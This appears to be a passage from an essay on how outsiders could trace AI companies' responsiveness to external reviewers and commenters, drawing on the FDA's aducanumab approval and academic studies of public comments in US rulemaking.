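In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee about aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. None of the 11 voting members accepted the drug's one successful trial as the main evidence that it worked. The FDA approved the drug the following June for a different reason, that it reduced amyloid plaques in the brain, which it had not asked the committee to vote on. Three committee members resigned after the approval. An AI company could similarly ask reviewers whether a model can build weapons and then base its decision on marginal risk.

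AI companies could easily copy the public vote, starting with OpenAI, whose Safety and Security Committee has confidential proceedings. But the FDA's rate of agreement is not a fair benchmark for them, because an AI company that consults reviewers about a model is deciding about its own product, while the FDA does not sell the drugs it judges.

### Public comments on regulations

To issue a regulation, a US agency usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and respond in writing to the significant ones. A court can strike down the final rule if the agency ignores them. The public record therefore contains most of what an outsider needs for the first three steps of tracing.

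Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, used such records to study about 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments. They found that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted, but did not appear to do the same for other groups. Golden (1998), in *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process*, looked at 11 rules from three agencies and found no undue influence by business. In her cases, agencies listened most to commenters who supported the proposed rule.

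Comments can evidently alter regulations, but with samples this small it is less certain whose comments do. Golden's result is also a reason to take the fifth step seriously. An agency that adopts its supporters' suggestions can report a high adoption rate while doing roughly what it already intended, and so can an AI company that adopts requests to loosen a rule it already found inconvenient.

Even these records are incomplete, because businesses and campaigners lobby agencies before the draft appears. A rule can therefore reflect their wishes without changing during the comment period. Agencies also have a legal reason to avoid big changes, because a final rule that departs too far from the draft may need another round of comments. A small difference between the draft and final rule therefore doesn't prove that outsiders had little influence.

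The methods of these studies can be applied to AI companies, but less of the data they need is available. An outsider can sort requests by who made them and by whether they would tighten or loosen a rule. But Anthropic doesn't have to show outsiders a draft, and neither it nor OpenAI has to answer comments one by one. The requests outsiders can count are mostly public ones from critics, researchers and survey participants. If a large customer privately asks for a looser rule and gets it, outsiders will see no sign that anyone requested the change.
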